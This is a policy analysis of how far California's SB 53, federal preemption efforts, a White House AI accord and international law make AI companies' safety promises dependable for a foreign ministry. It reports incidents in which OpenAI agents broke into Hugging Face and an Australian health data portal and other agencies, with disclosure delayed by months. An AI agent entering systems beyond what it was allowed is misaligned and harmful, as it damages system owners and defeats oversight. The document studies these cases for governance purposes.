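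Hugging Face discovered the attack, and journalists and Midas found other problems. No SB 53 incident report is known to have revealed any of them. But Midas could check OpenAI's releases against its promises partly because SB 53 requires companies to publish frameworks and transparency reports. Outsiders are therefore fairly likely to notice a missing document, but they have little chance of noticing an escape that the company keeps to itself, as the gap between 27 and more than 80 incidents suggests.

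California has shown that it will sue one of its most important companies within months of a serious incident. This should reassure a ministry that expected the state to protect OpenAI. However, Bonta could have brought much the same case without SB 53, because older laws already applied to a company that misled the public. The lawsuit is therefore mainly a reason to have more confidence in the voluntary pledge, and is weaker evidence of what codification adds to it.

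California does not appear to have publicly penalized any of the alleged violations under SB 53 by early December 2026. Eleven months is too short to conclude that the state will never seek a penalty, and some investigations may be confidential. But if the ministry halved its 60% estimate for punishment under SB 53 and kept its other original figures, including 80% for coverage, the law would hold the company to its promise in 13.6% of cases and add 6.8 points to the ministry's confidence. If the state won an SB 53 claim over a missing risk assessment, even for a small fine, the ministry would have good reason to raise the estimate again.

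## Whether federal power leaves the state laws standing

In the ministry's original example, SB 53 had a 90% chance of still being in force when a dangerous new model came out. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws since before SB 53 took effect, and some members of Congress want a national law that would override them. If SB 53 might be gone next year, the ministry can rely on it only for decisions it can reverse by then. For example, it could put off buying extra security software for six months and buy it if the law was no longer in force, but it could not safely cancel a five-year programme to replace hospital computers.

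The table treats the law's chance of survival as a yearly figure. The other assumptions are the same as in the example, including 50% confidence in the pledge alone and an 80% chance that the law covers the danger. The 80% figure fits misuse of a released model better than a model's escape during testing.

| Years the ministry has to rely on the law | Points added if the law has a 90% chance of surviving each year | Points added if it has a 70% chance |
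|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 2.5 |

Congress could override a state AI law, a court could strike it down, federal officials could withhold money until the state gave way, or the state could repeal it for its own reasons.

### Bills in Congress

The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution places federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by listing what states may no longer regulate. Courts can also find that a federal statute preempts a state law by implication, usually because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs the federal statute's purpose.

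In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which CSIS says would preempt existing and future state laws. In June the administration offered to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and age checks in return for preemption, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*.

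That same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers could release several generations of models in that time.

In July they and other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with a developer's size.

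The bill's preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what the California, New York and Illinois laws require. The word "new" might protect duties that states have already enacted, but a company could argue that it means any duty beyond the federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) says that states would keep their generally applicable laws. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would therefore be safer from preemption, because the laws it cites on unfair business practices and public nuisance apply to every industry.

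On 19 November Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal law would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. This would suit the ministry well, but somebody would have to decide which law is more protective. Illinois requires a yearly audit but lets the company pick the auditor. If the federal law required an audit every two years by a government-approved auditor, a company could ask a court to set the Illinois rule aside as less protective.

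None of these efforts had produced a statute by the end of November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that no AI bill from the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a House that Democrats control. A sweeping ban on state laws is therefore unlikely to pass soon. A bill with a federal floor could also fail, because it must pass the Senate and would normally need the signature of a president who has asked for preemption.

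### The executive order and what happened in Colorado

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. An executive order can instruct federal officials but cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal programme for expanding broadband access.

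Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". EPIC campaigns for strong state rules, but Butler's point is ordinary constitutional law. The president's power over the broadband money is also limited, because Congress sets the conditions states must meet to receive federal funds. A state that lost money could argue in court that Congress never set one about AI.

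In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override state statutes such as Colorado's wherever the two conflict. It had not adopted the statement by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The theory fits SB 53 poorly, because the main federal law that the FTC enforces prohibits deceptive business practices, and a state law against misleading statements about AI safety hardly conflicts with that.

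Colorado provides the best evidence that federal pressure can weaken a state law before any court rules on it. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the act with a law that mainly requires companies to give notices. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

But Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the old act when he signed it, warning that it would "create a complex compliance regime" (quoted in Frazier and Thierer, *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*). The lawsuits may only have sped up a change that Colorado's leaders already wanted.

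The three states with frontier AI laws have instead moved toward more regulation. Illinois adopted its yearly audits seven months after Trump's order, and California legislators are proposing stricter rules. But term limits require Newsom to leave office in January 2027, and the next governor may be less willing to defend SB 53 or build on it.

The Justice Department could also sue these states. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year mentions no suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or S.B. 315, but it is too short to list every case. In California, a federal agency could also use a contract to exempt a developer from part of SB 53 without going to Congress or a court, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

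### The argument from interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. A company could challenge SB 53 under this rule, known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

Frazier argues in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority* that the development of frontier models is a matter for the national government alone, because AI could help someone make a biological weapon that threatens the whole country. A developer also cannot practically do a separate training run for each state, since a run may take months and an enormous amount of computing. If California made a company change how it trains a model, people in Texas would get the changed model too, although they cannot vote in California.

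The main reply to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere faced most of the cost. The court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it has costly effects elsewhere. They disagreed about how to weigh those costs against a law's local benefits, and four would have let the challenge continue on that ground.

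Frazier reads the decision narrowly, arguing that a farmer can build new pens for pigs bound for California, but training a second frontier model would be "a billion dollar undertaking". The distinction is fair for a law that dictates how companies train their models, but weak against SB 53, because each company writes its own framework and can use the same one everywhere. Frazier and Thierer's complaint about a costly "patchwork" of state rules is also weak here, since the three frontier laws are very similar and exempt start-ups from their main duties.

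A stricter state law would not necessarily be worth more to the ministry, because a court may be more likely to strike it down. For example, the cap on computing power that Senator Becker proposed in California would directly change how companies train models that people use worldwide, which would make Frazier's argument much stronger.

Companies could also argue that compulsory reports violate their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate content such as hate speech. SB 53 should be easier to defend because it mostly requires facts about a company's own tests and precautions. But a company might object to having to publish its opinion of how likely its product is to cause a catastrophe.

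### What a state may promise abroad

California could not safely sign a binding promise to the ministry to keep SB 53 in force for ten years, or to fine a company at the ministry's request. The Constitution bars states from making treaties, and its Compact Clause requires the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" between a state and a foreign power. The Supreme Court has read the clause less strictly in cases about agreements between states, requiring consent only where an agreement increases the states' power at the federal government's expense. California officials can therefore meet the ministry, give it public information and probably sign a non-binding memorandum.

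State laws can also fail because they interfere with American foreign policy. In 1996 Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma (Myanmar). Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the federal statute preempted the state law. The president could not use the prospect of lifting sanctions to bargain with Burma if Massachusetts kept its own in place.

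SB 53 looks safe from this kind of challenge for now, because it treats all countries alike and Congress has passed no comparable statute. A state law that singled out Chinese models, or rewarded countries that adopted similar rules, would be at much greater risk.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is a closer parallel. California required insurers to disclose the policies that they and related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs claim payment. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a foundation and an international commission that relied on insurers' voluntary cooperation. The court struck down California's law by five votes to four because it conflicted with this policy, although the agreement did not expressly preempt state law.

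Like the insurance law in *Garamendi*, SB 53 is a Californian disclosure law that puts more pressure on companies than the president wants. But a challenge based on that case would probably fail at present. The White House's AI accord is with American companies and settles nothing with a foreign government. California also has a stronger interest in the safety of products its residents use today than it had in old European insurance policies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court described the *Garamendi* line of cases as narrow and refused to let a presidential memorandum override Texas' rules on criminal appeals.

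The challenge would become more serious if Washington signed an AI agreement with China or another country and the agreement relied on companies' voluntary promises. The ministry might welcome such an agreement, but it should first check whether the text preserves state law, because an agreement that doesn't could remove the only binding American rules.

### Washington's voluntary alternative

The administration briefly considered mandatory checks on new models. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would let developers release models only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that Trump's order of 2 June instead left pre-release testing voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, has testing agreements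 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ten days later, export controls cut foreigners off from Mythos and Fable, which shows that Washington can restrict a model quickly when it wants to. But the controls may have harmed the ministry as well as protected it. They kept a powerful hacking tool from foreign criminals, but also from foreign hospitals that could have used it to find flaws in their own software.

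On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that uses the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which Elon Musk signed for. Microsoft and Amazon, both signatories of the EU Code, are not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control:

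- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord gave no dates. A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed deadlines with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

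| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to check on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

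The accord goes further than state law in two respects. The companies have to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires any audit. The controls should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, including during training. SB 53 largely failed to cover this danger when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The commitments are much weaker on detail. The "minimum" standards are internal, so a company could set them low. The auditors have no deadline for their work and report to the company's own board. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* commits companies only to "aim" for the board meeting. A ministry could learn in January that every company had met every deadline and still not know how safe their models are.

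### What binds the companies that signed

The accord is not legally binding. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and AI firms should police themselves. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

A signatory could still face consequences under other laws. If a company claimed that an auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC or a state attorney general could sue it for deception. If it promised a yearly outside audit in the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for skipping one. Federal officials could also punish a company informally by giving contracts to its rivals, but they might instead reward a company that had broken the accord if it was useful to the military.

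### A federal statute or an accord in place of state law

A federal statute with the same duties as SB 53 would be more useful to the ministry than the state law, mainly because the federal government conducts American foreign policy. The president, unlike California, can make an agreement with the ministry's government, promising to enforce the statute and share incident reports in return for something. If the federal government then failed to enforce the statute, the ministry's government could withdraw its own commitments, and other governments would be less willing to trust American promises on other subjects. A federal statute would also last longer, because no state could override it and repealing it would normally take both houses of Congress and the president.

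Suppose the ministry has to rely on the law for three years. A state law with a 70% chance of surviving each year adds 5.2 points to the ministry's confidence. A federal statute with a 95% yearly chance would add about 13 points if federal officials were as likely as California's to punish a breach, at 60%. The federal statute would still add more than the state law as long as the chance of federal punishment stayed above about 24%. If the state law had a 90% yearly chance of survival, that threshold would rise to about 51%.

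That second comparison is a reason to keep the states involved. A president who wanted to protect a leading company could tell federal officials to leave it alone, but could not order California's attorney general to do so. Bonta, who holds that office, served OpenAI with a subpoena the day after it signed the accord at the White House. The ministry would therefore gain most from a federal statute with floor preemption, which would add a national enforcer and keep the state enforcers in place.

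A voluntary accord that displaced state law would usually leave the ministry worse off. If Congress preempted the state laws and imposed no duties of its own, the accord would have to add the roughly 14 points that SB 53 added in the one-year example to make up for the loss. Auditors and board committees might help a little, but a company could dismiss its auditor or leave the accord without breaking a law, and the ministry might not find out.

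The loss would be smaller for the risk that a model escapes during testing. SB 53 added only about 3 points there once the ministry had lowered its estimate of what the law covers, and the accord at least addresses that risk directly. A company that took the accord seriously might therefore do more for the ministry on this risk than SB 53 does. But a company can follow both, so the ministry doesn't have to choose between them unless Congress does. While SB 53 stands, a company that copies its accord commitments into its published framework also lets California enforce them.

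## What a foreign government can see, demand and enforce

Australia was in the ministry's position in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. The company did not tell the Australian government for almost three months, and it apparently had no legal duty to do so sooner.

### How Australia found out

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal model, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website where Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare insurance scheme, publishes health statistics. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the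 site, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

The dates below are in Australian time. *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (Tech Times UK, 2026) is the source for the referral to the national cyber security centre.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
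| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff first see the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

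The prime minister's office therefore heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and at least another 29 to report it, and the Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. A reporting law could have shortened the delay by about a month. Avoiding the rest would have required better monitoring at OpenAI and an Australian government contact point with staff on duty.

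Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had taken "way too long", according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). Hall's *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (2026) reported that Albanese also promised "legal consequences". But by November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

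OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had waited since mid-August because it wanted to give the government a full account. It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

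OpenAI's models had also entered systems at a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. The company decided that a fourth case, at the Institute of Health and Welfare, fell below its threshold for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". That may well be right, but OpenAI had set the threshold itself and also decided whether the case met it.

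### Who had to tell Australia?

SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report the breach to anyone, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around a website's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI, its developer. It is doubtful that the EU's rules applied either, because OpenAI was using the model internally and the harm was in Australia.

Suppose, though, that all these rules had been in force and had covered the breach. If the clock started on 12 August, the reports would have been due on these dates:

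| Rules | Report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 15 August | DIGIT, the state's AI office |
| EU Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 27 August | Office of Emergency Services |

Each deadline falls at least two weeks before OpenAI's email, but none of the reports would have gone directly to the Australian government. California may pass an incident report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Foreign governments are not on the list. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. The most likely route to the Australian government would have been through the US federal government, and officials in California and Washington would each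 have had to choose to share the report.

New York's act is slightly more open, since the "other governmental entities" with which DIGIT may share reports could include foreign ones.

Australia could have sent information to California. SB 53 requires the state to provide a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents (bill text published by Sidley), and the wording does not seem to exclude foreigners. But a government can use this channel only after learning of an incident some other way.

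### What Australia has sought since

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's own procedures, designed to deal with malicious hackers, did not suit an accident of this kind.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The one on reporting was only to "consider" a mandatory duty with a time limit, but Albanese said that companies would have to report. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would also create an AI safety regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches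 by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations under consideration, including publishing a safety framework and allowing independent evaluation of models. The AI Safety Institute, part of Australia's industry department, would do the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

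The government is also considering a criminal offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued that executives need to face criminal liability because it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough. The earlier arithmetic on fines supports his argument in the case of California's $1 million fine. A fine set as a share of revenue could be large enough, but Australia has not said how it would calculate its penalties.

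Australia's planned standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country and would cover security during development, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). If the final law keeps this approach, it could cover an internal model like the one that entered the portal. The EU's duties might not cover such a model, because they depend mainly on a company putting a model on the market.

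A law of this kind, like the EU's, needs leverage. The review recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. A regulator can more easily fine a company that has staff and property in the country. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk.

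Local investment could also make Australia more reluctant to punish a company that might leave. The same law would have much less effect in a small country where no AI company wants an office. Such a country would have to depend on the rules of the company's home state.

### What outsiders can read, and who can act on it

| | California | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Frameworks, reasons for changing them, transparency reports | Summaries where needed to reduce risk | Text of standards, list of approved services |
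| Confidential | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | Full model reports, test results | Companies' assessments, officials' tests, reasons for refusals |
| Who can penalise a company | Attorney general | Commission | Regulators |
| Duty to inform other countries | None | None | None in the AI rules |

A foreign reader learns most about individual companies from California. The AI Office knows more about each model than California does but publishes less. China publishes the exact pass rates its tests require, but an outsider can't see how any company performed.

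Redactions affect foreign governments more than other readers. SB 53 allows companies to remove material to protect American national security, which partly means keeping it from officials of other states. A foreign government may therefore learn that a framework has a section on protecting weights from foreign spies but be unable to judge those protections.

The ministry cannot sue under SB 53, but foreign governments can sue in American courts under other laws. In *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978), the Supreme Court let India and other countries sue American drug companies for damages over price-fixing. Australia could probably also sue for the cost of investigating and repairing its portal. It would have trouble under the federal hacking statute, which requires intentional access, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in. A claim for negligence or unfair business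 practices looks more promising.

If it succeeded, such a suit would compensate a government for its own losses. It would not make OpenAI follow its safety framework unless a court accepted a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" business practice and ordered OpenAI to stop. Congress could also block such suits in a federal AI law, as it has done for gunmakers. Mexico sued American gunmakers over violence by drug cartels, and in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously ended the case because a federal statute protects gunmakers from most such claims.

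In Europe, a foreign ministry can write to the AI Office but cannot make it open a case. The AI Act gives a formal right to complain about general-purpose models only to companies that build their own AI systems on them. Foreign states can bring cases in EU courts, and in 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions that affected it. Persuading the court to order an investigation would be much harder, because the Commission has wide discretion over which cases to pursue.

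China's Standardization Law lets any organisation or person complain about a violation, and officials must report the outcome to complainants who give their real names. A foreign hospital that bought a Chinese service could file such a complaint and also sue under its contract, but neither would help against a danger the standards do not mention.

Only the EU's rules expressly provide for sharing confidential information with foreign regulators. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share it if the other country has signed an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. For the ministry, this is probably the most useful clause in any of these laws. It requires no new legislation in Europe, but the Commission decides whether to share.

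### A statute is not a promise to other states

International law normally treats a domestic statute as a fact about how a state behaves, not as an obligation it owes to other states. California can repeal SB 53, and China can withdraw a standard, without wronging any other country. A ministry in another country that cancelled its hospital defences because it relied on SB 53 would have no claim if California repealed the law.

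The ministry might argue estoppel, the principle that a state may not go back on a clear representation after another state has relied on it to its detriment. This argument would probably fail, because California legislators addressed the law to companies and made no representation to foreign governments.

A state can, however, bind itself by a public declaration, without a treaty or anything in return. Australia helped establish this rule when it and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over nuclear tests in the atmosphere of the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, France's president and ministers said publicly that the 1974 tests would be its last in the atmosphere. In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the court held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France because it had meant them to, and that the cases therefore no longer had any purpose.

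The French promise covered only atmospheric tests. France moved its tests underground, and when New Zealand returned to the court in 1995, the judges dismissed the request because the earlier case had concerned atmospheric tests. A ministry negotiating over AI should therefore define words like "release" carefully, since a promise about released models would not cover those a company uses only internally.

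The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up principles on such declarations in 2006. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by a declaration, as can other officials with authority over the subject. The declaration must be clear and specific, and courts should read doubtful wording narrowly. A state may not revoke a declaration arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends partly on any terms the declaration set for ending it, how far others have relied on it, and how much circumstances have changed.

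Under these principles, the president or the secretary of state could make a binding promise about American AI policy, but Governor Newsom could not bind the United States by promising to keep SB 53. China's president or foreign minister could make a binding promise for China. A safety framework from a Chinese standards committee could not bind the country, however firm its language against loss of control.

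A government's declaration can make a domestic law safer to rely on, as a trade dispute shows. In 1998 the European Communities complained that an American statute let the United States impose trade sanctions before the World Trade Organization (WTO) had ruled on a dispute. The WTO panel had concerns about the statute's wording, but the administration had formally committed to using its powers only in line with WTO rules, and it repeated that commitment to the panel. In its report, adopted in 2000, the panel found no violation but warned that the finding would no longer hold if the United States withdrew the commitment. A president could similarly declare that the United States would enforce an AI safety statute and would give notice before changing it.

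### When a government answers for a company

A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that exercise governmental authority, and of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. OpenAI's agent therefore did not put the United States in breach of its duties to Australia merely because the company is American. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses because it had not controlled those operations. A government contract or a safety licence ties a company to the state much less closely than the contras were tied to the United States. Owning a developer would not make China responsible for the developer's conduct unless China had directed that conduct.

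A state can still be at fault for failing to control what happens on its territory. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible, although the smelter was privately owned, and ordered limits on the smelter's emissions. It limited this responsibility to cases where the injury had serious consequences and was established by clear and convincing evidence.

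In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 people died. The court ruled this way because Albania must have known of the mines and had not warned the ships. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines.

Together these cases support a due diligence duty, under which a state must take reasonable steps to stop activity on its territory from seriously harming others. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the court explained that the duty involves adopting suitable rules and enforcing them vigilantly. Codification is therefore relevant even though a statute contains no promise to foreigners. A government that had no rules on dangerous models, or ignored violations of the rules it had, would find it hard to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

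Incident reports could matter even more, because international law treats California's agencies as part of the United States. If the Office of Emergency Services received a report that an American company's agents were attacking a foreign power grid, the United States could not easily claim ignorance. SB 53 would not require the Office to warn the other country, but the reasoning in *Corfu Channel* suggests that international law might. A law that keeps such reports confidential could therefore increase the United States' legal liability.

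The argument is limited because governments disagree about how the duty applies to computer networks. Britain said in 2021 that state practice did not yet support a specific rule, while Australia has said that a state that knows of wrongful acts committed from its territory should take reasonable steps to end them if it can.

Australia would struggle to win a case over the Medicare portal. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and no public evidence suggests that the US government knew about the breach in time to prevent it. The International Court of Justice would also need both sides' consent to hear a case, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. Even a victory may bring little. Albania did not settle its debt to Britain over the Corfu mines until the 1990s.

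### What Beijing and Washington can infer

Hall thought it was perhaps a small relief that the victim was a close American ally. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that Australia wants OpenAI in the country, so the two should be able to work things out.

If the agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's server instead, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American computers weeks before OpenAI noticed it. They would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an intelligence operation, and SB 53 would not have obliged anyone to tell them. The US government would have the same problem if an agent from a Chinese laboratory got into an American agency's server.

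Chinese officials can still learn something about accidents and terrorism from SB 53. They can read what each large American developer promises to do about biological weapons, watch for changes, and see whether California sues. But they can infer almost nothing about American military use, which none of these instruments covers, or about whether Washington would restrain a company about to take a decisive lead.

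How far should the law change Beijing's mind? Suppose its analysts think there is a 30% chance that the United States would hold back a dangerous model during a race. They judge that a country willing to hold back would have had an 80% chance of producing a law like SB 53. An unwilling one would have had a 60% chance, because the law costs companies so little. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, gives

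(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 36%.

If Congress let a regulator block releases, and a willing country had a 40% chance of passing such a law and an unwilling one 5%, the same calculation would raise Beijing's estimate from 30% to about 77%. All these figures are invented, but they show why a rival should learn little from a law that mostly codifies what companies already do. The signal is even weaker because California wrote the law, and the federal government, whose intentions matter most to Beijing, has opposed state laws of this kind.

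A Chinese AI service's filing number shows that officials approved the service. But the standard they applied has no specific test for weapons or hacking, so the approval gives the US government hardly any reason to expect restraint on severe risks.

Although American promises are easier to read, many Chinese models are easier to check because the companies publish their weights. American testers can download a model and put their own questions to it without anyone's permission. If they asked 300 representative questions about making a virus and got no dangerous answer, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate of such answers was below 1%. They could also remove the safeguards, as a criminal might, and measure what the model can do without them. Chinese testers cannot do the same with a closed American model, and the export controls of June 2026 showed that the American government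 can cut off foreigners' access.

The binding rules that the LessWrong essay urged China to adopt would help, particularly if they covered published weights. But by the same reasoning as in Beijing's case, a Chinese rule that had visibly delayed an important model should persuade Washington much more than one that every company already met.

### Turning domestic law into an assurance

The easiest step would be for California to add foreign governments to the list of those who may receive incident reports. The ministry could then sign a non-binding memorandum with the Office of Emergency Services on how to handle the reports. California would still decide case by case whether to share, and few incidents would qualify unless legislators also broadened the definition.

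National governments could go further and agree to notify one another. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 led to a convention that September requiring states to promptly notify countries that a nuclear accident may affect. Rival states can make such agreements too. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

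For AI, the agreement should cover break-ins by agents even when nobody is hurt, set a reporting deadline such as 72 hours, and name an office on each side that is always staffed. A government can only pass on what companies tell it, so each country would need a domestic reporting duty at least as broad as the agreement. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the Australian review mention work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", which would be a natural place to start.

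Shared audits would let the ministry check compliance before anything went wrong. Illinois could let approved foreign officials read its auditors' unredacted reports, or the EU could use Article 78 to share its evaluations. Companies would object that every extra reader makes a leak more likely. That risk is serious when a report describes how to defeat a safeguard, so officials might read it on the company's premises, a condition Illinois already lets companies impose on auditors. Allies could probably accept this arrangement. Beijing and Washington would more likely begin by agreeing on test methods and running the tests separately.

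A treaty clause could make the domestic law an international obligation. Some American trade agreements already do this for labour law by forbidding each country to neglect enforcing its own statutes. The United States brought a case against Guatemala under such a clause and lost in 2017, about seven years after it first complained. The panel found some enforcement failures, but the clause covered only a sustained or recurring pattern that affected trade, which the United States had not proved.

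An AI clause should avoid that extra test. It could commit each country to keep a law that meets a stated minimum strength, enforce it in good faith, and give notice before weakening it. For the United States, the federal government would have to make the commitment. It could not force California to keep SB 53, but it could offer a federal statute in its place. A country could still leave the treaty, but if leaving took a year's notice, the ministry would have time to begin replacing its hospital software while the old safeguards still applied.

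## Evidence from climate law and data-transfer agreements

The probabilities in the ministry's example are invented, because no AI safety law is old enough for anyone to estimate real ones. Governments have much more experience with climate policy and data protection, where they have had to judge whether another country's domestic law makes its promises reliable. Researchers have measured whether climate laws work, and the EU's top court has twice rejected American arrangements for protecting Europeans' data.

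### What makes a climate pledge believable

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, and nobody can penalise a country that misses it. Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, asked 829 negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries how ambitious and how credible they found these pledges. The survey ran from September 2020 to January 2021 and had a response rate of 47%. The researchers then tested which features of a country explained its rating.

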